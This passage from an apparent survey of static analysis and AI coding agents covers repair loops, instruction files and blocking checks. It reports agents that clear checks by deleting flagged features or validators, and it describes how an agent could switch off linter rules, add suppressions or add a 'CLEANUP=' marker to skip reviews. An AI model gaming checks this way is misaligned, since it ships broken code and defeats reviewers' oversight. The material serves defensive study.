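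Surikov (2026), in *Securing AI-Generated Code*, tested four more capable models from Anthropic on 26 Python tasks. Each model wrote a program and then reviewed it for weaknesses. In one version of the experiment, the model repaired the program using only this review, general security advice and examples of known attacks. In the other, it also received the warnings from CodeQL and Bandit. Surikov ran each version ten times. The table gives the average number of warnings per program.

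| Model | First draft | Repaired after review | Repaired after review and warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.03 | 1.04 | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.09 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.44 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.58 |

Adding the analysers' warnings to the prompt reduced the number that remained for all four models, though the extra effect on Sonnet 5 was tiny. Opus 4.8 wrote the cleanest first drafts and had the smallest overall reduction in warnings, at 29%. Between 15% and 22% of the repairs introduced at least one new kind of warning, so the code needs another scan after every repair.

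Surikov used CodeQL and Bandit both to guide the repairs and to evaluate the results, the same arrangement that exaggerated the benefits on RiskyPy. Surikov also did not check whether the programs still worked. A model that removed a necessary feature along with its warning would have scored as well as one that made the feature safe, so the experiment can't detect overcompliance. Running these models on the BaxBench tasks would be a better test, because a server that no longer accepts connections fails immediately.

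## Whether the lesson of a warning lasts

A developer who replaces ECB encryption mode in one file after a linter warning may use it again in the next. A fix rate doesn't measure this, because it counts only whether flagged lines are fixed. Whether the developer stops writing such lines matters most in projects without a linter and in code whose mistakes a linter would miss.

### Counting changes that needed no warning

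Luo, Mukherjee and colleagues at Amazon tried to measure this kind of learning in *Long-term Static Analysis Rule Quality Monitoring Using True Negatives*. They studied CodeGuru Reviewer, an analyser that comments on changed lines during the company's code reviews. They had noticed that developers can learn from warnings even when the fix rate is low. For example, a developer may leave a weak cipher in place because another program still depends on it, but choose a better one for the next project.

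For each rule, they looked at merged changes that used the functions the rule is about. They counted a change as "fixed" if an early version had a warning and the merged version had none, and as "not fixed" if a warning remained. If the change never triggered a warning, they called it a "true negative". For a cipher rule, a change that calls `Cipher.getInstance` with a safe mode is a true negative, while a change to the colour of a button doesn't count at all. The measure is then

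$$\text{true-negative rate} = \frac{\text{true negatives}}{\text{true negatives} + \text{fixed} + \text{not fixed}}$$

Suppose ten developers each make five changes that involve encryption and five that open files. The encryption rule has a one-click fix, which they nearly always use without ever looking at what it does. The file rule has no such fix. Each developer breaks it once, half of them repair the code, and all of them follow it from then on.

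| | Encryption rule | File rule |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant changes | 50 | 50 |
| Changes with a warning | 50 | 10 |
| Fixed | 45 | 5 |
| Fix rate | 90% | 50% |
| True-negative rate | 0% | 80% |
| Merged with the problem | 5 | 5 |

The encryption rule has a much better fix rate, although nobody has learned anything from it. Each rule let five bad changes through, so the code is equally safe while the linter is running. If the team moves to a project without the linter, it will probably keep making the encryption mistake every time.

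### What Amazon found

Luo and colleagues followed developers for up to 12 months after their first warning from each of five new rules. One rule warns when a Java program opens a stream of files or lines and never closes it, which can eventually crash the program. Of the 246 developers who received this warning, 142 (58%) fixed the code before merging it. Only 62 of the 246 later merged another change that the rule applied to. In that second change, 48 of the 62 (77%) wrote code that triggered no warning, 4 received a warning and fixed the code, and 10 received a warning and did not fix it.

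The fix rate among people who got a warning therefore fell from 58% to 29% (4 of 14), even though most of the 62 were now writing acceptable code. Fourteen people are too few to rely on, but Luo and colleagues give a plausible reason to expect this. Developers who agree with a rule stop triggering it, so those who still get warnings are increasingly those who disagree.

Results differed widely between rules. The last column of this table gives the share of developers with at least three relevant changes who avoided or fixed the problem in at most half of their later relevant changes.

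| What the rule asks for | Developers warned | Rarely complied later |
|---|---|---|
| Close file streams | 246 | 19% |
| Handle failures in a batch of database operations | 509 | 28% |
| State which types of web request a function accepts | 317 | 38% |
| Handle failures in a batch of queued messages | 252 | 46% |
| Name the expected owner of a storage location | 1,192 | 81% |

The two rules about batches require almost the same thing, and developers commented on them about equally favourably. Luo and colleagues suspect that developers take a failed database operation more seriously than a failed message. The comments wouldn't show this, because developers who now write the code correctly get no warning to comment on.

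### Learning or ordinary variation

These figures are weaker evidence of learning than they look. Luo and colleagues began following each developer at a change that had triggered a warning, so the true-negative rate starts at zero and can only rise. Suppose a group of developers ignores warnings but closes file streams 77% of the time out of habit. Each would enter the data with a change in which they forgot to, and 77% of them would get the next relevant change right, the same rate as at Amazon.

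To rule this out, the researchers would need to know how often the same developers complied before their first warning. Better still, they could hide a new rule's warnings from a random half of developers for a few months and compare the two groups. Luo and colleagues call their work an experiment, not a user study, and say that none of the results are meant to be statistically significant.

The study followed individual developers, so careless people leaving and careful ones replacing them can't explain the result. But three-quarters of the developers warned about file streams made no second relevant change, and those who did may have known the subject better.

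Copied code is harder to exclude. A developer who pastes a correct call from a neighbouring file, or whose AI assistant writes the line, produces a true negative without knowing the rule. Because a true negative means only that the analyser raised no warning, a developer who had learned to disguise the problem would also count as a success.

Differences between rules may reflect how easy it is to comply by accident. To name the owner of a storage location, developers must add a value that the program can run without and that they sometimes don't have. I expect few true negatives for this rule, even among developers who remember the warning.

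### Students and long-running projects

There is little other evidence on whether programmers remember warnings. The FixDroid experiment, for example, compared code that people wrote while the plug-in was running, so it doesn't show what they would write without it.

The question matters especially to teachers, because their students will move on to other tools. ESIDE is a plug-in for the Eclipse editor that gives students instant security warnings, detailed explanations and ready-made repairs. In *Comparing Educational Approaches to Secure programming*, Tabassum, Watson and Lipford (2017) compared it with "security clinics", which are one-on-one discussions of a student's code with a teaching assistant. *Training for Security* (Nocera, Romano and colleagues, 2025) reports that the comparison comprised two studies with 36 students in all, who did programming tasks of 15 to 20 minutes and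 then filled out a survey. Both methods had difficulty motivating students to practise secure programming. If a personal conversation had the same difficulty, the wording or timing of ESIDE's warnings was probably not the main obstacle. But tasks this short can't show what students remember a month later.

Nocera and colleagues planned a longer comparison at the University of Salerno. In one year, 120 students built 45 online shops without an analyser, and SonarQube found 1,882 security concerns in them, about 42 per shop. The next year's students were to use SonarLint, which shows warnings in the editor. The design has two weaknesses as a test of learning. The second group would see the warnings the whole time. SonarLint also uses the same rules as SonarQube, so a lower count might mean only that students had cleared their warnings.

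Project histories cover much longer periods. In *A Longitudinal Study of Static Analysis Warning Evolution*, Trautsch, Herbold and Grabowski (2019) ran the Java analyser PMD on up to 17 years of history from each of 54 open-source projects. The trend in warnings per line did not differ significantly between years when projects used PMD and years when they did not. Warnings per line fell in 19 of 24 projects after they added PMD to their build, but they were falling in most projects anyway, so this is weak evidence of a lasting effect.

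A project's record can't show whether any individual developer learned from the warnings, because developers join and leave, and having PMD in the build doesn't mean anyone read its reports. Most of the large changes concerned braces and naming. Security may be different, as Trautsch and colleagues cite a study of 116 projects by Aloraini and colleagues in which the density of security warnings stayed constant between 2012 and 2017.

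### Instruction files

A correction given to a language model disappears at the end of the session unless something stores it. A team can store it in an instruction file or a searchable library of past feedback, and an AI company can train it into its models.

The usual instruction file is AGENTS.md, or CLAUDE.md for Claude Code. The harness loads it when a session starts and keeps it in the model's input throughout. After finding ECB in the notes app, a developer could add the line "Encrypt notes only with the function in `NoteCrypto`". *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (Dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's advice to update the file when Claude makes the same mistake a second time.

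Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) report in *Do They Do as They Are Told?* that agents follow such instructions more often than not. They collected 621 versions of instruction files and 6,541 changes that agents had made in the same 268 projects. A language model turned each instruction into a small program that checks whether a change complies. The researchers kept a program only if it passed enough test cases and agreed with at least one other program the model had written independently. Agents followed some instructions consistently and others almost never.

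Like Amazon's evidence, this evidence lacks a comparison. An agent that names its variables as the file requires might have done so without the file. Researchers can easily make that comparison with a model by running the same task many times with the instruction and many times without it, whereas a programmer would remember earlier attempts.

Two studies have compared runs with and without instruction files, mainly to see whether the files helped agents complete their tasks. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, analysed 288 runs by Claude Code and Codex and found no measurable effect, with any difference likely to be smaller than 10 to 15 percentage points. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) tested four agents. Developer-written files helped slightly and model-written files hurt slightly, but neither effect was significant, and both kinds of file raised costs. The agents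 generally followed the instructions, which led them to test more and explore more widely. These results don't show that a stored security lesson is useless, because a program that encrypts with ECB can still complete its task. To test whether the lesson works, researchers would have to count how often the mistake comes back.

Few teams seem to record security lessons. Voria and colleagues cite a study of 2,300 instruction files in which 14.5% specified anything about security, compared with 69.9% that gave implementation details.

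### An instruction or a check

Many instruction files for AI agents contain rules that a linter could enforce, which Dos Santos and colleagues call "lint leakage". They used a language model to search the instruction files of 100 popular projects for such rules. It flagged 62 files, and one of the researchers confirmed 58 of them. In Google's `adk-python` project, for example, the file included rules to indent by two spaces, keep lines within 80 characters and write class names in a certain style.

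Dos Santos and colleagues define lint leakage as repeating rules that automated tools already check, but the model had only the instruction file, not the project's linter settings. The 58 files therefore contain rules that a linter could check, and in some projects the instruction may be the only place the rule exists. The researchers also did not measure the harm, relying instead on practitioners' advice that such rules take up space and distract a model from more important instructions. Anthropic recommends keeping these files under 200 lines, but *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) notes that earlier advice about their length and layout had not come from controlled comparisons.

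A rough calculation shows when repeating a rule is worthwhile. Let *L* be the length of the instruction, which the model has to read in every session, and *R* the amount of text that the model reads and writes when it has to repair a mistake after a warning. If the instruction reduces the share of sessions with the mistake by *d*, it saves text when

$$d > \frac{L}{R}$$

A 30-word instruction that avoids 2,000-word repairs saves words overall if it prevents the mistake in more than 1.5% of sessions. For indentation, a formatter can correct the code without involving the model, so *R* is close to zero and the instruction is never worth including. An instruction for the cipher rule might well be worthwhile, even though a linter also checks for ECB. The calculation leaves out any distraction the instructions cause, which could make a long list of them less useful than their individual savings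 added together.

Saving text matters little for a security rule, because agents ignore some instructions. If a program can recognise the mistake, the team needs that check even if it also writes the instruction. Voria and colleagues turned most of the observable instructions they studied into checking programs, so teams could probably automate many more of their rules.

Instructions are better when the right choice depends on information a linter doesn't have. An instruction such as "This server runs in a container and must listen on `0.0.0.0`" explains why a warning is wrong, and might prevent the kind of overcompliance that broke the BaxBench servers. "Treat the text of a note as private" requires judgement about which data the code handles. The `adk-python` developers later moved their style rules to a separate file that agents load when they need it, which saves space but still relies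 on the model to follow the rules.

### A library of past feedback

An instruction file becomes hard to manage once it holds hundreds of lessons. Firouzi and Ghafari propose keeping the lessons in a library and giving the model only those that fit the current task, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. In their design, analysers and language models examine the generated code, and human experts review the report. When the experts disagree with the report, the system stores their explanation. Two reviewers must approve each new entry, partly to stop an attacker from planting bad advice.

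When a developer makes a request *q*, the system gives each stored document *d* a score:

$$S(q,d) = \pi(d) \cdot t(d) \cdot R(q,d)$$

Here π is higher for the experts' feedback than for general security advice, *t* is the trust placed in the document, and *R* is its relevance to the request. Suppose an expert's note has π = 1, *t* = 0.9 and *R* = 0.6, for a score of 0.54, and a general advisory has π = 0.7, *t* = 0.8 and *R* = 0.8, for a score of 0.45. The note ranks first although it is less relevant. If the two contradict each other, the system lowers the advisory's score further, for example by half, and asks the experts to review both. Trust in a document rises when experts accept the resulting code without further edits, and falls otherwise.

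Firouzi and Ghafari have not tested the design. Their main support for it is an example in which GPT-4o repeatedly wrote a flawed check on web addresses and the analysers raised no warning. When the researchers mentioned the type of attack, the model found the flaw and repaired it. This shows that the right hint can help, but a person chose it, and a library would have to find it automatically for a new task that may be worded differently.

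Under the rule for storing feedback, the system also stores nothing new when an analyser correctly reports ECB and the experts agree, so the model may make the same mistake again. The library would mostly record the analysers' errors, and only its general security advice would cover the coding mistakes they catch. Stored advice can also go out of date, as FixDroid's recommended encryption mode did.

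### Training on analyser results

Training changes the model itself, so the lesson doesn't take up space in the input. In one possible method, the model writes many programs, an analyser scans them, and training makes the model more likely to write programs like those without warnings. The reward would also have to depend on whether the programs pass tests, because an empty program has no warnings.

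The quality of the lesson then depends on the analyser. Given the precision and recall that Firouzi and Ghafari report, Semgrep would misclassify about 37% of the programs in their sample and CodeQL about 32%. A checker that never raised a warning would misclassify 39%. Their stated agreement rates, 65% for Semgrep and 61% for CodeQL, don't quite match these figures but are no more encouraging. Penalising only programs that both analysers flag would raise precision to 76% but leave 70% of the vulnerable programs unpenalised.

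An analyser makes the same errors each time, so they would matter more than random errors, which tend to cancel out over many thousands of programs. If it misses a server check that stores `true` in a variable before returning it, training would reward that version every time the model wrote it. The model could end up writing code that merely avoids warnings, as in the repair loops, but the habit would now carry over to every project.

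Training is also a poor way to teach a model a lesson that applies in only one place. A model trained to avoid `0.0.0.0` would get container-based servers wrong for everyone, whereas a team can correct a line in AGENTS.md in a minute.

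## Rules that block a change

Developers who keep giving an agent the same instruction sometimes replace it with a check that the agent has to pass. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) quotes one who sees a repeated instruction as a sign of "a missing hook". A hook is a script that the harness runs at a set point, such as after every edit. Another developer got tired of writing the same review comments and built a linter that runs before each commit, when a change is saved to the project's history.

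Instructions alone can be unreliable. *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (2026) examined logging, the code that records what a program does as it runs, in 4,550 agent pull requests from 81 open-source projects. Only 4.7% of the pull requests came with explicit logging instructions, and agents ignored those instructions 67% of the time.

A blocking check fails the build or prevents the merge until the author removes the flagged pattern or someone approves an exception. The author therefore can't overlook the warning or put it off. But the check also stops the author's work for a false positive, which they could dismiss in seconds if it were a review comment.

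### Compiler errors at Google

Google can block a change with presubmit checks, which run when a programmer sends the change for review and again before it enters the codebase. A team can use them to require, for example, that a change has no Tricorder warnings of a certain kind. Compiler errors block a change earlier, by stopping the program from building. Google tries never to show compiler warnings, because its developers repeatedly ignored them, so a check either breaks the build or appears at review.

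Sadowski and colleagues give four conditions for turning a check into a compiler error:

- Programmers can easily understand it.
- They can easily fix the problem, if possible with a ready-made change.
- It has no effective false positives.
- It concerns whether the code is correct, not its style or good practice.

The check must also be fast, since it runs on every build. A rule against ECB encryption would probably not qualify to block a change, because it can wrongly flag RSA ciphers, and moving to a safer mode may mean converting users' existing data.

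Google also has to fix every existing violation before it turns on a new error, or the projects containing those violations would stop building. For example, one check catches misuse of a common Java formula that condenses a 64-bit number by combining its two halves. On a 32-bit number, the formula combines the number with itself and always gives zero. Google fixed 31 cases before making this an error.

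To do this at scale, engineers run the new check over the whole codebase and generate a fix for each violation. Another tool splits the fixes into small changes, tests them and sends each one to the team that owns the code. In a survey of developers who had received such fixes, 57% were happy to get them, 41% were neutral and 2% were unhappy. Developers usually leave warnings about old code alone, but these fixes reach them already written and tested.

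Some serious problems never become compiler errors at Google because no tool can fix the existing cases automatically and there are too many to fix by hand. Language models might be able to fix them. *WhatsCode* (2025) describes a system at WhatsApp that goes through existing linter warnings and gives a model the message and 10 to 20 lines of code on either side of the problem. A person reviews each fix that passes the system's checks. WhatsApp wanted to reduce the number of warnings, but a team could use the same method to prepare for a blocking rule.

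### How many projects enforce their rules

Most open-source projects have been less strict. *How developers engage with static analysis tools in different contexts* (Vassallo, Panichella and colleagues, 2020) examined the contribution guidelines, build files and analyser settings of 176 popular projects on GitHub. Of these, 66% defined how contributors should use particular analysers, but only 37% of all the projects, or a little over half of those with a policy, enforced this for new contributions.

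Projects that do enforce their rules may choose different ones from Google. Vassallo and colleagues cite research by Zampetti and colleagues (2017) in which most of the build failures caused by analysers were about coding standards, whereas Google keeps such rules out of its compiler. These figures also predate coding agents, and projects that now receive many agent-written changes may have become stricter.

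### GitHub's checks on agents' code

GitHub has scanned its own coding agent's work since October 2025 (*Copilot coding agent now automatically validates code security and quality*, 2025). CodeQL looks for vulnerabilities, a second tool checks newly added libraries against a database of known problems, and a third looks for passwords and keys in the code. Copilot also reviews its own change. It then "attempts to resolve" any problems before it finishes the pull request. GitHub later extended the three security checks to other companies' agents, including Claude and Codex (*Security validation for third-party coding agents*, 2026).

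GitHub promises only that the agent will try to fix what the tools find, so this is a repair loop rather than a block. There is also little evidence of its effect. GitHub credits the checks with preventing "hundreds" of potential leaks and vulnerabilities between October 2025 and June 2026, but doesn't say how many changes were scanned, what share of the warnings were correct or how many repairs broke something. GitHub's *Application card* for its agents explains how the company tests new models, with measures such as the share of tasks completed, but has no results for the security checks.

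A project that wants to block merges has to set up a rule to do so. GitHub's *Code scanning merge protection* describes a rule that stops a merge if a required analyser has found a sufficiently serious problem, is still running, or has not been configured for the project. Administrators can choose how serious a security problem must be to block a merge, from "critical" only to any severity. The US Department of Veterans Affairs' *Code Scanning Policy* requires new problems that CodeQL rates "high" or "critical" to be fixed before the merge, and anyone who dismisses a warning without a fix must justify it.

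The block applies only if all the lines that a warning identifies are part of the change. This spares authors from fixing old problems, but it can also let new ones through. Suppose an agent deletes a line in the notes app that checks the user's input, and an unchanged line further down passes the input to the database. CodeQL may now warn about the unchanged line, but the merge can still go ahead.

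### Filters that act before the code is saved

Meta's *CodeShield* is a filter that can block a model's code before it enters a project. According to its documentation, a first scan takes under a tenth of a second and settles about 90% of cases. Anything suspicious goes to a slower scan, which takes about 0.3 seconds on average. Developers who build the filter into an application decide what it does with insecure code.

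*Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (2023) reports that the detector behind CodeShield had a precision of 96% and a recall of 79%, based on 50 pieces of model-written code per programming language that the researchers labelled by hand. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) gives the same figures, apparently from the same exercise, and cautions that CodeShield is "not a panacea". The code came from Meta's own test cases for insecure code. Precision would probably be lower in everyday work, where a smaller share of the code is insecure. The figures also measure only detection, not whether a programmer or model writes safer code after CodeShield blocks the first attempt.

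Semgrep sells a plug-in that uses hooks to scan every file Claude Code writes, so the scan runs even if the agent doesn't call it. The company advertises that 95% of scans finish in under five seconds and that customers run more than three million a week, but these figures don't measure whether the code is safer.

### Agents that delete the flagged code

An agent can satisfy a check without fixing anything. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) measured how often this happens. She prepared 25 pull requests for ten open-source projects. Each added a small feature and contained one or more planted defects, mostly violations of project rules, such as a new command without the required test. Claude Code then tried to repair each pull request five times with each of three models, giving 125 runs per model in each version of the experiment.

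In one version, the agent reviewed the change without help. In the others, a commercial checker called CodeAssure reported where the violations were and what a repair should achieve, and the agent got a second attempt if problems remained. Agents sometimes cleared a violation by deleting a file that the pull request had added, which also removed the new feature. CodeAssure can also report such deletions as problems, so Wynter ran it with and without that check. The table shows the number of runs, out of 125, in which the agent removed the feature.

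| Model | No checker | Checker without deletion check | Checker with deletion check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 19 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 31 | 29 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44 | 17 | 0 |

A block that tested only whether the defects were gone would have passed 97% of Sonnet's runs in the middle column, but the agent produced a repair that compiled and kept the feature in only 70% of them. With the deletion check, that share rose to 90%, compared with 46% for Sonnet working alone.

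The deletion check detects only missing or emptied files, so it misses code deleted from a file that still has other content. In two Python pull requests, a validator (a function that checks data) relied on code that the project's rules did not allow in that part of the program. Agents often removed the violation by deleting the validator and keeping the file, which also removed the check on the data.

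Wynter's company sells CodeAssure, and her team planted the defects and wrote the program that scored the repairs. CodeAssure detected all 31 defects, whereas nine free analysers with standard settings together found 8. A team whose checker misses more would see smaller gains. These concerns apply less to the comparison between the last two columns, where the checker and the defects were the same.

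### A rule for deciding when to block

A simple formula, offered here as an illustration, shows what the decision depends on. Let *p* be the rule's precision, *L* the average loss if a real flaw reaches users, and *C* the average cost of blocking code that was fine. Blocking pays when

$$p \times L > (1-p) \times C$$

Suppose a security rule has a precision of 20% and a shipped flaw creates ten hours (600 minutes) of work. Each block then saves an average of 0.2 × 600 = 120 minutes. If a person wrote the code, a wrong block might take an hour to resolve, because the author has to work out that the warning is false and get an exception. Wrong blocks therefore add an average of 0.8 × 60 = 48 minutes of work per block, so blocking is worthwhile even though four blocks in five are wrong.

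An agent can try again at little cost. In Wynter's experiment, Sonnet's average bill with the checker was $0.17 per pull request, including any second attempt. But the agent may respond to a wrong block by changing code that was correct, as the models that Lunghi and colleagues tested usually did with the servers' network address. For an agent, *C* therefore has two parts:

$$C = r + b \times D$$

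Here *r* is the time a person spends on a retry (say, two minutes), *b* is the chance that the agent breaks the program without anyone noticing before release, and *D* is the time lost to that breakage (say, 400 minutes). The value of *b* depends mostly on how good the project's tests are.

| Author | *C* in minutes | Cost per block, (1 − *p*) × *C* | Saving per block, *p* × *L* |
|---|---|---|---|
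| Person | 60 | 48 | 120 |
| Agent, good tests (*b* = 2%) | 10 | 8 | 120 |
| Agent, poor tests (*b* = 50%) | 202 | 162 | 120 |

The case for blocking the agent is stronger than the case for blocking the person when the tests are good. If the tests are poor, the same rule does more harm than good, and it would need a precision of just over 25% for its benefits to equal its harms.

The formula assumes that the flaw would have shipped without the block. If developers already fix 70% of these problems after a review comment, blocking prevents only the other 30%. The saving then falls to 36 minutes, and the block no longer saves more time than it takes, even for a human author. The saving also shrinks if the agent removes the flagged pattern but leaves the weakness.

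Google requires compiler errors to have no effective false positives, which is much stricter than this formula. One reason may be that the formula treats each block separately. A compiler check runs on every build for every programmer, and a few bad blocks could make people distrust the rest.

### Who may grant an exception

Some warnings are wrong, so a blocking rule needs a way to make exceptions. GitHub's *Delegated alert dismissal* describes a process in which people who can edit a project's code have to request permission to dismiss a warning, and an organisation's owners or security managers approve or deny the request. According to GitHub's *Delegated alert dismissal for code scanning and secret scanning now available* (2025), each request needs a written reason and goes into an audit log. GitHub warns that the process can cause friction and that a team needs enough reviewers.

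This arrangement is particularly useful for agents' changes, since the person who started the agent is often the only one who looks at the result. But a reviewer who sees dozens of requests a day may start approving them automatically, as people do with permission prompts. GitHub also lets organisations allow apps to approve requests (GitHub, 2025). That could work for clear-cut cases, such as fake passwords in test files, but if the app is a language model, the exception may go through without a person seeing it.

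A developer or agent can silence a warning by dismissing it through GitHub or by changing the linter's settings. These settings usually sit in a file beside the code, so an agent that can edit the whole project can switch off a rule in the same change that breaks it. A team can prevent this by checking each change against the settings as they were before the change, or by keeping the settings where the agent can't edit them. Wynter made the rule files read-only, so her experiment doesn't show how often agents would have edited them.

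GitHub keeps some of these controls out of its agent's reach. Copilot can push changes only to a single branch, which is a separate copy of the code, not directly to the main version. GitHub says only an administrator can switch off Copilot's validation tools. By default, a project's automated workflows don't run on Copilot's changes until a person approves them. GitHub tells that person to check any edits to the workflow files especially closely, and many projects run their linters from these files.

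Exceptions built for people can also be too easy for an agent to use. At Google, some teams' presubmit checks skip any change whose description contains "CLEANUP=", which helps engineers making the same edit across a huge codebase. An agent that writes its own descriptions could add that marker to any change.

### Suppressions written by agents

Read-only settings can't stop an agent from adding suppression comments, because these go into the code it is supposed to edit. No published study seems to have counted how often agents do this without being told to. Wynter's deletions are the closest measurement, and they suggest that agents will sometimes get past a check in the easiest way available.

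A harness can count the suppressions before and after a change and hold the merge for human review if the number has gone up. It helps if the agent explains each suppression. *AgenticTyper* (2026) applies this to agents that add type information to old JavaScript programs. If an agent can't resolve an error without changing what the program does, it adds a suppression, marking suspected bugs for a person to review and giving harmless cases a neutral explanation.

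*AgenticTyper* also checks for bad repairs. After each edit, a hook strips out the type information, compares the remaining program with the original, and alerts the agent if they differ. This works because type information shouldn't affect how the program runs. A security fix usually has to change what the program does, so it needs tests instead.

A broad suppression can also hide later warnings. Joos and colleagues therefore told their agent to prefer SonarQube's single-line suppression comment over an annotation that silences one rule across a whole method or class. Where an analyser allows it, suppressing one rule on one line would hide even less.

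### Delay and false confidence

The case for blocking a change is strongest where nobody may read a warning. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) studied 4,762 agent pull requests that maintainers had merged or closed without comment. The changes substantially increased complexity and other quality problems, and maintainers still accepted many of them. Someone may have read the code and said nothing, but a warning would have depended on that person's attention, while a block would not. Complexity would make a poor blocking rule, though, because it is a matter of degree and often has no simple fix.

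Blocking also causes delay, even when the code is fine. GitHub's merge protection holds every change until the analysis finishes, including an urgent fix for a vulnerability that attackers are already exploiting. Administrators can turn off individual checks, and GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent’s validation tools* (2026) gives a slow CodeQL analysis as a reason to do so. A month later, GitHub began running the checks in parallel, which cut validation time by 20%, according to its *Copilot cloud agent’s validation tools are now 20% faster* (2026). Waiting matters less for an agent than for a person, but it still delays the reviewer who needs the finished change.

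A team can limit the disruption by introducing a rule as a review comment and letting it block changes only after its warnings have proved reliable. Google has done something similar with some review-time checks, which were optional at first and became standard after developers came to trust them.

False confidence is harder to notice than delay, because a change that passes looks the same whether it is safe or the analyser missed the problem. One of Wynter's pull requests gave a shared function a new required input but left four existing calls without it. CodeAssure reported only one of the four. In four of five runs, Haiku corrected that call and stopped, and CodeAssure then reported nothing more. Without CodeAssure, Haiku repaired the defect in all five runs. The two larger models did so with or without it, by giving the new input a default value. CodeAssure now reports all four calls,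 but any analyser will still miss some problems.

People may also review less carefully once a check has passed. Suppose a project's changes contain 100 vulnerabilities and reviewers catch half, so 50 get through. The team then adds a block with a recall of 28%, about what Bandit achieved on real Python vulnerabilities. It stops 28, so reviewers now have to catch 22 of the remaining 72, or 31%, to match the old result. If they trust the block and catch only 10, 62 get through, 12 more than before.
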